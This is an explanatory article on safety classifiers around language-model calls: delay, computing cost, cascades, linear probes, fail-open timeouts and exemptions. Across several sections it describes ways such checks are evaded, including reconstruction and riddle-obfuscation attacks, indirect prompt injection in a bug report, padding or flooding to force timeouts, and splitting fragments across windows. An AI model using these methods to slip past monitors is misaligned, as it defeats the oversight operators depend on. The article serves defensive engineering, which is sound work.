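# Running safety classifiers on every AI request: delay, cost, and exemptions for trusted users and batch traffic

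## What a safety classifier does around a model call

Companies that offer large language models, and many of the firms that build products on them, run a safety classifier alongside the main model. The classifier scores a request or an answer for prohibited content, such as instructions for a weapon, or for signs of an attack, and the software around it acts on the score. Some classifiers are separate models, and others are small attachments to the main model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, builds its classifiers by prompting or fine-tuning versions of Claude to detect particular policy violations, and can run several at once during a conversation. External classifiers are becoming a standard layer of deployment, according to *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a paper that introduces one.

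Each check takes time and computing power, and some checks block legitimate work. Operators therefore have a reason to skip them for trusted customers and for batch jobs, where nobody is waiting for a response.

### The path of one request

Suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant why a login page keeps crashing. The assistant is an application, and the model behind it usually runs on the servers of another company, the provider. The application sends the provider the question along with its own standing instructions, the earlier turns of the conversation and perhaps some source files. The model produces its answer one token (a fragment of a word) at a time, and the provider usually streams the tokens back as they appear.

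An input classifier checks the prompt and can stop the request before the model produces anything. An output classifier checks the model's answer, either whole or in pieces. Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers were a pair of this kind, trained on synthetic examples generated from a written list of permitted and prohibited uses.

The pair is vulnerable because the output classifier checks the answer without the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two attacks that got past it. In a reconstruction attack, the attacker scatters fragments of a harmful question through something innocent, such as the functions of a computer program, and tells the model to reassemble the question and answer it. In an output obfuscation attack, the attacker has the model answer in coded language. In the paper's example, a riddle stands in for a request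 to make hydrochloric acid. The answer uses only the riddle's poetic names for the ingredients, so it looks harmless to anyone who has not read the riddle.

Such tricks make the model's answers less accurate. Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, but two attacks that combined fragments with disguised output lowered its score to 32.3% and 49%. The gap between those two scores is worrying because it suggests that a better disguise might reduce accuracy even less.

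Anthropic's remedy was the exchange classifier, which first assesses the prompt alone, as an input classifier would. It then keeps scoring while the model writes, reading each batch of new tokens together with the prompt and the answer so far. Anthropic compared the two designs by red-teaming, in which recruited testers try to defeat the safeguards. It counted an attack as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it drew detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. Testers found 13 of these in 695,000 queries against the old pair of classifiers and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier.

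Two is a small number to estimate a rate from, and the two systems guarded different Claude models, although Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this mattered much. Still, the difference is in the direction one would expect, since the exchange classifier has both halves of the conversation. That classifier also cost more to run. Anthropic later reduced this cost with a cascade, in which a cheap classifier checks every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a more expensive classifier.

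### From a score to a decision

A classifier returns one or more numbers. OpenAI's free moderation service for developers takes text or images and returns a score between 0 and 1 for each category of harm, and an overall flag. The filters described in Google's *Understand and configure safety settings*, a guide for developers who use its Gemini models, rate both the probability that content belongs to a harmful category and how severe the harm would be. Either rating can be high while the other is low, as when a friendly insult scores high on probability and low on severity.

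A threshold turns the score into a decision. One way to choose it is to run the classifier on ordinary conversations and see how many it flags. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds in their first comparison so that the classifiers refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. A classifier's flag rate is the share of all traffic it flags, rightly or wrongly. A false positive is a legitimate request that it flags. A stricter threshold catches more attacks but also produces more false positives.

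Anthropic applies what it calls a "safety margin" to Claude Fable 5, one of its more capable models. It blocks any cybersecurity request that doesn't look very clearly safe, including many it would prefer to allow. The margin is wider than it was for earlier models.

An operator can also use two thresholds. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), a filter named Jev rejects prompts that score above the upper threshold. It passes the rest to the model and checks the answer only if the prompt scored between the two thresholds. In the same study, the input filter caused most of the needless refusals on XSTest, a benchmark designed to provoke over-caution. Jev blocked 24 harmless prompts, and the model refused only three more.

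Once the score has crossed a threshold, the operator can do several things with the request.

- **Block it.** Under Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the application gets back a normal response marked as a refusal, usually with the policy area that triggered it, such as "cyber" or "bio". The refusal can come before any output or partway through, and in the second case the application should throw the fragment away. When the model itself declines, by contrast, the application receives ordinary text. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* adds a practical trap: the application must remove or rephrase the offending turn, or the refusals will continue.
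- **Reroute it.** An application can ask Anthropic to retry a refused request on another model, and for some categories that means a less capable one. The response names the model that answered. Later turns of the same conversation can then go straight to the substitute for about an hour. Some categories have no recommended substitute, and there the refusal stands.
- **Allow it but keep a record.** Google lets developers keep the scores while turning off the blocking, so that they can apply rules of their own. Records can also feed penalties. OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk, and an organisation that repeatedly reaches the high levels first gets errors and a warning email, then loses access to the model if the requests continue, usually after seven days.

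Below the threshold, the request simply goes through.

A classifier's effect depends on when it runs as well as what it decides. A blocking check must finish before the request or answer can proceed. An asynchronous check runs while the answer is being sent to the user, so it can only cut the answer off or report it. Offline monitoring reviews stored traffic after delivery, so it can use slower and better methods but cannot prevent the answer. When OpenAI suspects a violation, it may switch a user to blocking checks, holding back a streamed answer until further checks have passed.

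### Why a model that already refuses gets a second check

The usual reason for adding a classifier is that users find jailbreaks, prompts that get round the training that teaches a model to decline dangerous requests. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which accompanied the release of Claude Opus 4, explains the reasoning for biological and similar weapons. Anthropic was mainly worried about sustained help with a long project that can fail at many points, rather than about single facts. For example, it did not design the classifiers to withhold the chemical formula of sarin, although they often do. To get sustained help, an attacker needs a universal jailbreak, one that works reliably on question after question. A classifier makes such a jailbreak harder to find, because the same prompt has to get past both the model's training and the classifier while leaving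 the answer good enough to use.

Updating a classifier is also much less work than retraining the main model for every new jailbreak. When someone reports one, Anthropic can generate many variants of it and train a classifier on them, which it aims to do within days or weeks. Classifiers can also address risks specific to one product. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) points out that a model's built-in training does not cover everything a particular application needs to prevent. For example, a bank may not want its assistant to recommend shares, though there is no general reason for a model to refuse.

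How much protection the second layer adds depends on whether it fails on different requests from the first. The evidence suggests that their failures overlap. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) wrote each of 647 harmful requests at three levels of bluntness, keeping the intent the same. The model tested, Gemma-4-31B, answered 12 of the requests in their bluntest form and 340 when the wording only hinted at the aim. All seven classifiers and internal monitors in the main comparison also flagged the softer wording less often. With thresholds that flagged 1% of harmless prompts, each was between 1.1 and 6.4 times as likely to catch a request the model refused as one it answered.

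Karne tested openly available classifiers and research monitors, not the systems that Anthropic or Google run in production. Fine-tuning one classifier on requests at every level of bluntness partly fixed the weakness, raising its catch rate on the answered requests from 24% to 89%. But a deployer who multiplies the model's failure rate by the classifier's, as if the two were independent, will underestimate the combined failure rate.

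### Why the check runs on every call

A conversation can be harmless for three turns and become harmful on the fourth, so a clean result on the first request doesn't cover text that arrives later. Not all of that text comes from the user. Many applications now run agents, which are models that work through a task in steps and call tools such as a web search or a file editor. Each tool result is added to the model's context and becomes part of the next call.

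Indirect prompt injection places hostile instructions in a document, web page or message that the model reads on a user's behalf. For example, the assistant helping the programmer with the broken login page might search the web and open a bug report in which somebody has planted an instruction to copy out the firm's passwords. The programmer has done nothing wrong, and the first input check had nothing to find in the request.

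Vendors have responded by adding more places to check. Microsoft's Foundry, a service for building AI applications, lets developers scan an agent's traffic at four points: the user's input, the agent's proposed tool call, the content the tool returns, and the final output. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification, an open standard, defines eight, including a check of the full context before a model call and a check of each tool result before it goes back into that context.

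None of this coverage is automatic. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide to its toolkit for building agents, says that input checks run only for the first agent in a chain and output checks run only for the agent that produces the final answer. To check what happens in between, a developer has to attach separate checks to the tools. In Microsoft's service, the settings a developer assigns to an agent completely replace those of the underlying model. If the agent's settings omit tool calls, the service doesn't scan them, however strict the model's settings are.

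### Who runs a classifier, and who can switch it off

Providers run classifiers for a short list of severe harms, regardless of what the application is for. Anthropic's classifiers covered only biological weapons when it released Claude Opus 4, but they now cover cyberattacks as well. Cyberattacks are harder to classify because much cybersecurity work is dual-use, meaning the same content serves both defence and attack. Anthropic's classifiers for Fable 5 therefore distinguish four classes of request. They are meant to block requests for ransomware and similar tools. They are also meant to block high-risk dual-use work such as writing exploits, even though security professionals do this every day. They block a large fraction of low-risk dual-use requests and are meant to allow plainly defensive work, such as fixing known flaws.

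Application builders have different concerns, so they add classifiers to catch prompt injection, leaks of personal data and content that doesn't belong in their product. OpenAI gives the example of a customer-support assistant with a check that rejects requests for help with maths homework. Builders write these checks, decide what they block and can delete them whenever they like.

Between the two lie filters that the provider hosts and the builder adjusts, and the rules for these vary.

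| Classifier | What it targets | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|
| Google's built-in protections | Severe harms, including child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons | No customer |
| Google's configurable filters | Harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit and dangerous content | The application builder, in the settings |
| Microsoft's content filters | Hate, sexual content, self-harm, violence | Only customers whom Microsoft has approved |
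| Anthropic's real-time classifiers | Biological weapons at first, later cyberattacks and other areas | Anthropic, which exempts some vetted users |
| Checks built with OpenAI's toolkit | Whatever the builder chooses | The application builder |

When a builder turns off Google's filter for dangerous content, the built-in protections keep running, so some checks on weapons remain. Saying that an application has "turned off safety filters" therefore means little without specifying which filters and who runs them.

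### What the checks cost, and who gets excused

A blocking check adds delay and uses computing power, because a second model has to process what the main model read or wrote. It also produces false positives, which most affect people whose ordinary work resembles an attack, such as malware analysts, virologists, and security testers hired to break into their clients' networks. An asynchronous check removes most of the delay but still uses computing power and produces false positives.

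An exemption is a rule that switches off or loosens a classifier's blocking for a named user, organisation or kind of traffic. One common kind covers vetted users, people or organisations whose identity and purpose the provider has already checked. Anthropic, for instance, loosens its blocking classifiers for security professionals who qualify for its Cyber Verification Program. The other common kind covers batch traffic, requests that a customer submits in bulk for processing within hours. Delay hardly matters for these requests, so the case for exempting them depends on computing cost and the nuisance of false positives in a job that nobody is watching. Batch traffic is not automatically exempt. Anthropic warns developers to look for refusals in their batch results, where refused requests are listed as succeeded.

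## How much delay a check adds before, during or after the answer

After sending a request, a chatbot user waits for the first piece of the answer, a delay called the time to first token, and then for the rest. A safety classifier can lengthen either wait, depending on when it runs and whether the software holds anything back until the classifier finishes.

Some requests take much longer than others, so engineers describe delays by percentiles. Half of all requests finish within the median latency, 90% within the P90 latency, and 99% within the P99 latency. If a service has a P90 of 100 milliseconds (ms), one request in ten may still take a second or more.

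### Checking the request

Let C be the time the input classifier takes, and let M be the time the model would need on its own to produce a first token. With a blocking check, the model starts only after the classifier has finished:

time to first token = C + M

The check adds its full time. In return, nothing can escape before the verdict, because the model hasn't started.

The classifier and the model can also start together. In this parallel mode, the software holds the first token until the classifier has passed the request:

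time to first token = the larger of C and M

A check that runs in parallel with the model adds delay only if it takes longer than the model takes to start answering, and it adds only the difference. If the model takes 400 ms to start, a 60 ms classifier adds nothing and a 600 ms classifier adds 200 ms. If the model had to wait for the check to finish before starting, the classifiers would add their full 60 ms and 600 ms.

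A classifier that runs while the model starts up adds no delay if it finishes first. The operator wastes the computing power that the model has already used on rejected requests, but for an ordinary chatbot this waste is usually small because most requests pass.

Holding back the first token until the classifier finishes protects only the reader of the text, because an agent may call a tool while the classifier is still running. Cancelling the agent afterwards doesn't unsend an email or restore a deleted file. Even looking something up can do harm, since a web request can carry a stolen password in its address.

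OpenAI's agent toolkit, the Agents SDK, can run input checks before the agent starts or in parallel with it, which is the default. If a request fails a parallel check, the SDK stops the agent, which may already have used tokens and run tools. If the developer chooses to run the check first, the agent never starts on a rejected request, but every accepted request has to wait for the classifier.

A sensible compromise is to run the classifier in parallel with the model but hold any tool calls until the classifier returns its result. The model has to write a tool call before the software can run it, and a fast classifier will usually have finished by then, so this saves nearly all the time that full parallel running saves.

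### Checking the answer

The simplest output check scores the whole answer before releasing any of it, so the answer can't be streamed. Losing streaming usually delays the user far more than running the classifier does. An answer that would have begun to appear after half a second appears all at once, perhaps ten seconds later.

Checking the answer in chunks restores some streaming. The software holds each chunk until the classifier passes it, so the first text appears once the model has written one chunk and the classifier has checked it. Smaller chunks shorten the initial wait but require more checks and give the classifier less new text to judge each time.

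The total delay depends on whether the model keeps writing during the checks. If it does, and the classifier keeps pace, only the last check delays the complete answer. If the model has to stop and wait for each result, n checks of c milliseconds each delay the complete answer by n × c milliseconds.

*ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the smallest possible chunk, checking each token before releasing it. Its classifier is a small attachment of about 16 million parameters that uses the main model's internal activations, as the even smaller linear probes do, instead of processing the text again. In tests on Qwen3-8B, an open model, with one NVIDIA A800 GPU handling one request at a time, the check added 2.33 ms per token. For a 1,000-token prompt and a 1,024-token answer, this raised the total time from 19.32 to 21.71 seconds, or 12.4%.

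The check's added delay per token barely changed as the prompt grew from 128 to 2,048 tokens, because the main model had already processed the prompt. A separate classifier would have had to process the longer prompt itself. The measurement is less informative about a busy server, where many requests share a GPU.

Checking every token also gives a classifier a thousand chances to raise a false alarm in a thousand-token answer. Wei and colleagues first trained their classifier in the usual way, labelling every token of a harmful answer as harmful, even the harmless opening words. On one benchmark, that version flagged 137 of 467 safe answers at some point while they streamed. They trained the final version on targets that rise where the harm appears to begin, and it flagged 38 (8%). Ordinary traffic should produce a lower rate of false alarms, because the benchmark draws its prompts from a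 set built around risky topics.

Harmful text can still reach the user when a classifier checks every token. The software withholds the token that triggers the alarm, but the user has already read everything before it. Wei and colleagues count an alarm near the end of an answer as a full success, so their detection scores don't measure how much a user would have read by then.

An asynchronous check adds no delay for the user, who can nevertheless read whatever the model writes between the start of a harmful passage and the moment the software cuts the stream.

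The table below compares the modes for an invented case. The model takes 400 ms to start and then writes a 500-token answer at 20 ms per token. Each check takes 60 ms.

| Mode | First text appears after | What can escape before the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking input check | 0.46 s | Nothing |
| Parallel input check, first token held | 0.40 s | Tool actions, unless the software holds them too |
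| Output check on the whole answer | 10.44 s | Tool actions taken along the way |
| Output check on chunks of 50 tokens | 1.44 s | Earlier chunks that looked harmless; tool actions |
| Asynchronous output check | 0.40 s | Text written before the cut; tool actions |

Four of the five rows include tool actions, and even the slowest mode doesn't prevent them. If a shop's agent issues a refund halfway through its work and a check on the final reply then blocks the message, the refund still stands and the customer sees only a refusal. To stop an irreversible action, the operator needs a blocking check directly before the tool call.

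*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes classifiers used at Uber to keep customer-facing agents to their jobs, so that a ride-booking assistant doesn't give medical advice. One blocking check covers the user's request and another covers the agent's final response, but neither inspects the steps in between. The paper notes this gap and lists checking tool calls before they run as future work.

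### How long real classifiers take

Uber's engineers wanted each check to take such a small share of the application's own processing time that users wouldn't notice it, so they aimed for 90% of classifier calls to finish in less than 100 ms. Models accessed through OpenAI's and Anthropic's APIs could not meet this target consistently because the network and remote servers added too much delay. The team therefore chose Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model it could run on its own machines. The model has about 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token.

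Much of the classifier's speed comes from writing only one token, allow or block, and from reusing earlier work on its input. It spends nearly all its time processing the input, and about 93% of the input tokens are instructions and policy that never change, so the server processes that part once and reuses the result. The server also refuses any prompt of more than 4,096 tokens, which limits the delay in the slowest cases.

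Pal and colleagues measured the classifier on a single accelerator at loads of 5 to 50 requests a second. The median delay was 19 to 25 ms and the P90 was 57 to 61 ms, well inside the target. The P99 rose with the load from 77 ms to 104 ms, crossing 100 ms at 30 requests a second, even though the accelerator was never more than 65% busy. An operator who wants the slowest 1% of checks to be fast must therefore pay for a good deal of idle hardware.

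These figures exclude delay from the network and the application around the classifier. They are also much lower than the median of 95 ms that the team recorded for the same model when comparing candidates, which is about four times the later figure. According to the paper, the new serving system reduced the delay by about 30%, which explains only part of the difference. Anyone planning a similar system should probably assume the larger number until they have their own measurements.

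The same comparison shows why a team can't pick a model on size alone. Qwen2.5-3B, the smallest, was the fastest at 81 ms, but it approved only 49% to 67% of legitimate requests. The deployed model took 14 ms longer and approved at least 99% of them. Qwen3-8B approved fewer legitimate requests than the deployed model and was also slower, with a median of 170 ms, because it uses all its parameters on every token.

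*Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) uses a much smaller model, with 33 million parameters, to turn the prompt into a list of 384 numbers, which a simple statistical classifier then scores. The version using logistic regression had a median delay of 41 ms and a P99 of 326 ms when processing one prompt at a time on a Tesla T4, a modest and widely available GPU. The test covered only 100 prompts, so the P99 depends on the one or two slowest and could easily differ in another run.

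The paper's headline claim, that the system catches 95.9% of harmful prompts in 37.6 ms from end to end, combines results from two versions of the classifier. The version that caught 95.9% took 70 ms on average to run its full pipeline. The 37.6 ms comes from a faster version and adds up the times of its parts without the overheads between them. That version's full pipeline averaged 55 ms. Neither average is slow, but a delay budget based on 37.6 ms would be too low.

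Small classifiers also miss some attacks. At its default threshold, Reflex-Guard caught none of 60 prompts built with DrAttack, a method that hides a harmful request inside an innocent-looking template. A much lower threshold caught them all without flagging any of 2,000 harmless prompts. But Ahmed and colleagues found that threshold by testing on the attack itself, which an operator facing a new attack could not do.

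At the other extreme, some classifiers write out their reasoning before they decide. The 8-billion-parameter version of GuardReasoner, for example, writes about 269 tokens of reasoning for each input. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *REALGUARD*, trained a version that reasons in its internal states and writes only the verdict. At the same size, this reduced the time per input from 792 ms to 57 ms. They processed inputs in batches of eight on an unspecified GPU.

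Their comparison with other classifiers shows how closely the delay follows the amount of text each one writes.

| Classifier | Tokens written per input | Time per input |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3-8B | 3 | 29 ms |
| RealGuard-8B | 15 | 57 ms |
| WildGuard | 21 | 74 ms |
| Roblox Guard 1.0 | 54 | 244 ms |
| GuardReasoner-8B | 285 | 792 ms |

Without the written reasoning, the classifier's average F1 score, which penalises both missed harm and false alarms, rose from 83.95 to 84.91 across three tasks. However, its score on prompts written to deceive a classifier fell from 93.64 to 92.60. For a blocking check, losing about one point on those prompts seems worthwhile to save more than 700 ms. Operators who want explanations can produce them afterwards. Liu and colleagues built a separate decoder that does this in about 245 ms when an auditor asks.

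The results of these four studies cannot be ranked because the hardware, batch sizes and text lengths differ. They do show that a competent blocking check can take well under 100 ms in the typical case. The slow cases are harder to control, and they matter most when one task needs many checks.

### Fifty calls in a row

Consider an agent that makes 50 model calls, one after another, to fix a fault in a program. The software runs two blocking checks per call, one on what goes into the model and one on what comes out. At 25 ms each, roughly the upper median in the Uber measurements, the checks add

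50 × 2 × 25 ms = 2.5 seconds

If each model call takes three seconds, the job takes two and a half minutes without the checks, which add less than 2%. A chatbot user might accept a single 792 ms check from GuardReasoner, but 100 of them would add 79 seconds to the agent's job, lengthening it by more than half.

The estimate of 2.5 seconds is probably too low because it is based on a median, which doesn't reflect how long the slow checks take. The total should be calculated from the mean. For Reflex-Guard with logistic regression, the mean was 53 ms and the median was 41 ms, so 100 checks would take about 5.3 seconds rather than 4.1. Pal and colleagues don't report a mean, but their P90 is more than twice their median, which suggests a similar gap.

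An agent job that runs 100 checks will also probably hit at least one slow one. Each check has a 99% chance of staying under its P99 delay. If the checks are independent, the chance that all 100 do so is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one exceeds its P99 is about 63%.

Real checks aren't fully independent because they share servers, and an overloaded server slows many checks at once. As a result, fewer jobs have a slow check than if the checks were independent, but those jobs have several.

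Developers can reduce this delay by running the input check on each call in parallel with the model, which in this example saves up to half of the 2.5 seconds. When the output is a tool call with lasting effects, the output check still has to finish before the tool runs.

### What the cloud platforms offer

Most application builders use the streaming checks on the platform that hosts the model rather than writing their own. The setting they choose determines how much unchecked text their users can see.

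Microsoft's Azure runs both the prompt and the answer through a set of classifiers. By default, it collects the answer in a buffer, filters the buffered text and then releases or blocks it, so the user sees the text arrive in bursts. *Announcing new AI Safety & Responsible AI features in Azure OpenAI Service* (Zarfati, 2023) introduced an alternative, the Asynchronous Filter, as a coming preview. With this setting, Azure streams the answer immediately and filters it at the same time.

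Microsoft guarantees a signal within roughly 1,000 characters of the offending text, or about 170 English words, and the stream then stops. That is enough text for a complete recipe or a short piece of malicious code, so the limit gives little protection against severe harms, though it may be acceptable for an insult or a stray obscenity. The application also has to remove what it has already displayed, since stopping the stream doesn't clear the user's screen.

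Customers who use the asynchronous setting can also lose some legal protection. Microsoft's Customer Copyright Commitment covers them against certain copyright claims over what the models write, but protected material that the filter flags only after the user has received it might not qualify. The bill is the same in both modes, because Azure charges for the prompt and every token the model wrote before the filter stopped it. A long answer wrongly blocked near its end therefore costs almost as much as the full answer.

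Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offers a similar choice in Bedrock, its service for running models. According to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, Bedrock's default, synchronous mode holds one or more chunks of the answer until it has finished scanning them. AWS says this delays the chunks but makes the filtering more accurate. The asynchronous mode sends the chunks while the scan runs, so the user can read text that the filter later rejects.

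By default, Azure and Bedrock hold back streamed answers until a classifier has checked them, which is slower but safer. OpenAI's Agents SDK defaults to the faster mode for input checks, in which the agent can start before the check finishes. A developer who combines them without reading the settings may delay harmless sentences while letting an agent act on a request that no classifier has approved yet.

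Developers sometimes switch away from the default buffered filter to get faster answers. In a 2024 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT4o Hangs after first chunk*, a developer whose answers kept stalling on Azure switched to the asynchronous filter and reported that they now came at "lightning speed". The help pages for AI SDK, a toolkit for building applications on language models, list the same switch among users' fixes for slow streams, under the title *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*. Developers who find this safety setting presented as a fix for lag may change it without ever considering what the buffer was for.

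### When the check misses its deadline

Every blocking check needs a time limit, because otherwise a broken classifier would freeze the whole application. The operator must also decide whether the system lets a request through unchecked (failing open) or refuses it (failing closed) when the limit passes without a verdict.

Failing open exempts some requests from checking without anyone having approved the exemption, and it may not appear in any policy. The number of exempt requests depends on the deadline. Suppose an operator ran Uber's classifier at 50 requests a second and cut off every check at 100 ms. The P99 at that load was 104 ms, so slightly more than 1% of checks would miss the deadline. Over a day of steady traffic, more than 43,000 requests would go unchecked on a single accelerator. A system that only just met the P90 target of 100 ms would let through about ten times as many.

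Azure's documentation has described a filter that fails open. If the filter is down or can't finish in time, the request completes anyway, and the response contains an error in place of the filter's results. An application that looks for this error can withhold the answer or run its own check, but one that only checks whether the request succeeded will treat the unfiltered answer like any other.

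Failing closed means refusing a request when its check misses the deadline, which is a bigger problem for agents because one job can need many checks. If 1% of checks miss the deadline, 63% of jobs with 100 checks will hit at least one refusal. Few companies would ship an agent that breaks down on most of its long jobs for no reason the user can see. Companies therefore have a strong incentive to fail open, and it grows with the number of checks per job.

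If delays are random and independent, allowing one retry cuts the chance that a check times out for good from 1% to 0.01%, and only about 1% of the 100-check jobs would fail. The retry doubles the longest wait, but only for the few checks that need it. Spare machines help in the same way. Uber's system sends requests only to healthy workers in the same region, and the application can switch to another region if the first one fails.

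Attackers can also cause delays deliberately. A classifier takes longer to read a longer text, so an attacker can pad a request until the check times out. An attacker can also send a flood of harmless requests and include the harmful one while the classifier is overloaded. Retrying the check doesn't help with a padded request, and during a flood it adds to the load. If the system fails open, the 1% of requests that go unchecked will then contain far more than 1% of the attacks.

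A single timeout rule for the whole application makes little sense. A customer-service bot that can only quote opening hours can fail open without much risk, as long as the operator logs the missed checks and reviews them later. An agent about to transfer money should fail closed and tell the user that a check timed out, so that they don't mistake the refusal for a judgement on the request. The worst arrangement is a timeout that a programmer chose for speed without telling the people responsible for safety.

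### When the text is too long for the classifier

A classifier can read only a limited amount of text at once, and operators often set a lower limit to reduce the delay. When a text exceeds the limit, the software can reject it, report an error, cut it short or split it into pieces.

Uber's system rejects classifier prompts longer than 4,096 tokens before they reach the accelerator, so that they don't delay other requests. In a sample of 23,738 production prompts, 2.1% exceeded this limit. Pal and colleagues do not specify what the application then does with the customer's message. If it treats the rejection as a block, about one check in 48 fails on length alone, and customers who paste in long complaints will be affected most. If it treats the rejection as a technical error and continues, the same prompts go unchecked.

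Cutting the text short is more dangerous because the classifier still returns a normal score, with no sign that it covers only part of the text. For example, SIREN, one of the baselines in the ADTGuard experiments, receives the prompt followed by the answer and reads at most 512 tokens in total. If the software keeps the beginning, as is common, a 512-token prompt leaves no room for the answer. The classifier would then score the same prompt repeatedly, whatever the model wrote.

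When Wei and colleagues tested two other classifiers on public datasets, they had the software raise an error if a text was too long instead of silently truncating it. This is also the better design for production, because someone then has to choose between failing open and failing closed, whereas silent truncation always fails open.

Splitting the text avoids both problems, but a 20,000-token document then needs five windows of 4,096 tokens. Checking them at the same time on separate machines adds little delay but uses more hardware. Each window can also raise a false alarm. If the chance is 1% per window and the windows are independent, a harmless document has about a 5% chance of being blocked. An attacker can scatter the fragments of a harmful request so that no window holds enough of them to look suspicious, much as the reconstruction attacks on Anthropic's classifiers did within a single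 prompt.

Agents run into these limits sooner than chatbots do, because the context grows with every tool result while the classifier's window stays the same size. If the operator checks only the newest tool result, the delay stays constant, but the classifier doesn't read the earlier context. If the operator checks the whole context at every call, and each step of the 50-call job adds 2,000 tokens, the last check reads 100,000 tokens and the 50 input checks together read about 2.5 million.

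## How cascades and probes cut computing cost and wrongful blocks

An operator can hide a check's delay by running it while the model starts up, but this doesn't reduce the computing cost or the number of legitimate requests the classifier blocks. Anthropic has published figures for both since 2025, which makes its Constitutional Classifiers a well-documented attempt to reduce them.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) described the first version in *Constitutional Classifiers*. Their prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, because they had prioritized resistance to attack above everything else. They then greatly expanded the list of permitted uses, reset the thresholds, made the training data more varied and built the classifiers on Claude 3.5 Haiku instead of the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A revised version covering chemical, biological, radiological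 and nuclear weapons had a false-positive rate of about 1.74%. Another version, covering only chemical weapons, raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the main model.

The 0.38 figure comes from 5,000 conversations, so it represents a net 19 extra refusals. The true rate could plausibly be from 0.2% to 0.6%. If a model costs $10 million a month to run, a 23.7% computing overhead adds almost $2.4 million a month.

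A smaller classifier would save money but weaken the defence. Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers of five sizes on the same data, and the larger ones consistently caught more attacks at the same false-positive rate. Anthropic therefore needed a way to keep a large classifier but use it less often.

### Sending less traffic to the expensive classifier

The successor system, which Cunningham and colleagues described in January 2026, first introduced an exchange classifier that reads each answer together with its prompt. This increased computation by 50%, because a model the size of Haiku replaced the smaller one that had read the answers.

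The cascade brought the cost back down by running the expensive classifier only on exchanges that a cheaper one had flagged. The average cost per exchange is

cost = c₁ + e × c₂

where c₁ is the cost of the first stage, c₂ is the cost of the second, and e is the escalation rate, the share of traffic that the first stage passes on. In Anthropic's cascade the first stage cost about a third as much as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. If the second stage costs 1 unit, the total is

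0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43

The cascade therefore costs less than half as much as running the expensive classifier on everything. Although each first-stage check is cheap, the first stage accounts for 77% of the total because it runs every time.

Cunningham and colleagues report a larger saving than this, a factor of 5.4 over the exchange classifier, but much of it came from a newer base model and streamlined software. They credit the updated second-stage classifier alone with a threefold reduction. Multiplying that by the cascade's factor of 2.3 gives almost 7 rather than 5.4, so the published figures are not quite consistent. By either figure, the newer model and better engineering saved at least as much as the cascade did.

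The first stage can be oversensitive because a false alarm there only triggers a second check, which the user doesn't notice. So Anthropic's team set the first stage's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks in their internal test sets. A legitimate request is now blocked only if both classifiers flag it.

The drawback of a cascade is that the expensive classifier can't catch harmful exchanges that the cheap one misses. If the cheap classifier flags 98% of harmful exchanges and the expensive one catches 95% of those, the cascade catches about 93%, slightly fewer than the expensive classifier would catch alone.

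OpenAI also uses two tiers, but its first tier works differently. Cunningham and colleagues quote its GPT-5 documentation, in which a fast classifier determines "whether or not the content is related to biology". If it is, a second classifier runs, which uses more compute.

How often a topic filter escalates requests depends heavily on who the customers are. On a general chatbot, few conversations concern biology, so the second classifier rarely runs. At a drug company, both classifiers would run on nearly every request, and the cascade would use more compute than the second classifier alone. Anthropic's first stage checks for signs of an attack, so a biologist's routine questions should usually not be escalated.

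### Why a probe costs almost nothing

The first stage accounts for 77% of the cascade's compute, so escalating fewer exchanges doesn't help much. Halving the escalation rate to 5% would save only 12% of the total. The larger saving has to come from a first stage that uses less compute, and Anthropic used linear probes to achieve this.

While a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, the activations, which the model uses for its next steps and then discards. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

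p(harmful) = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, b is a constant and σ is a function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The main model has already computed the activations while processing the text, so the probe needs only one multiplication and one addition for each.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the computation a probe needs using Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, which they take to have 46 layers with 4,096 activations each. A probe on all the layers needs 2 × 46 × 4,096 operations per token, or about 377 thousand. Running Gemma 3 4B as a separate classifier would take about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many. By the same method of counting, the main model needs about 54 billion. The separate classifier would therefore add about 15% to the total computation, and the probe less than a thousandth of 1%.

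Training a probe to score text as it streams takes care because the labels cover whole exchanges, so a harmless opening is labeled harmful if the conversation later turns bad. If the same opening also appears in a harmless exchange, ordinary training pushes the probe to score it as equally likely to be harmful or harmless. The team gave most weight to the tokens where the probe was most confident of harm, so the opening had little effect on training. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens during training. In use, a similar running average prevents one odd word from cutting off an answer.

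In a test on about 7,000 stored exchanges from red-teaming, the probe let through fewer harmful answers than the smaller of the cascade's two classifiers and almost as few as the larger. But it flagged more harmless scientific requests, a serious weakness for anyone doing dual-use work.

In the final system, the probe scores every exchange but cannot block one by itself. When its score passes a threshold, a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange too, and the software combines the two raw scores. These can be any positive or negative number, with higher numbers indicating harm:

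final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Suppose the probe returns a mildly suspicious 2 and the classifier returns a strongly harmless −4. The final score is 1.1 − 1.8 = −0.7, so if the blocking threshold is zero, the system lets the answer continue. Combining the scores helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. On attack attempts, their scores were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers.

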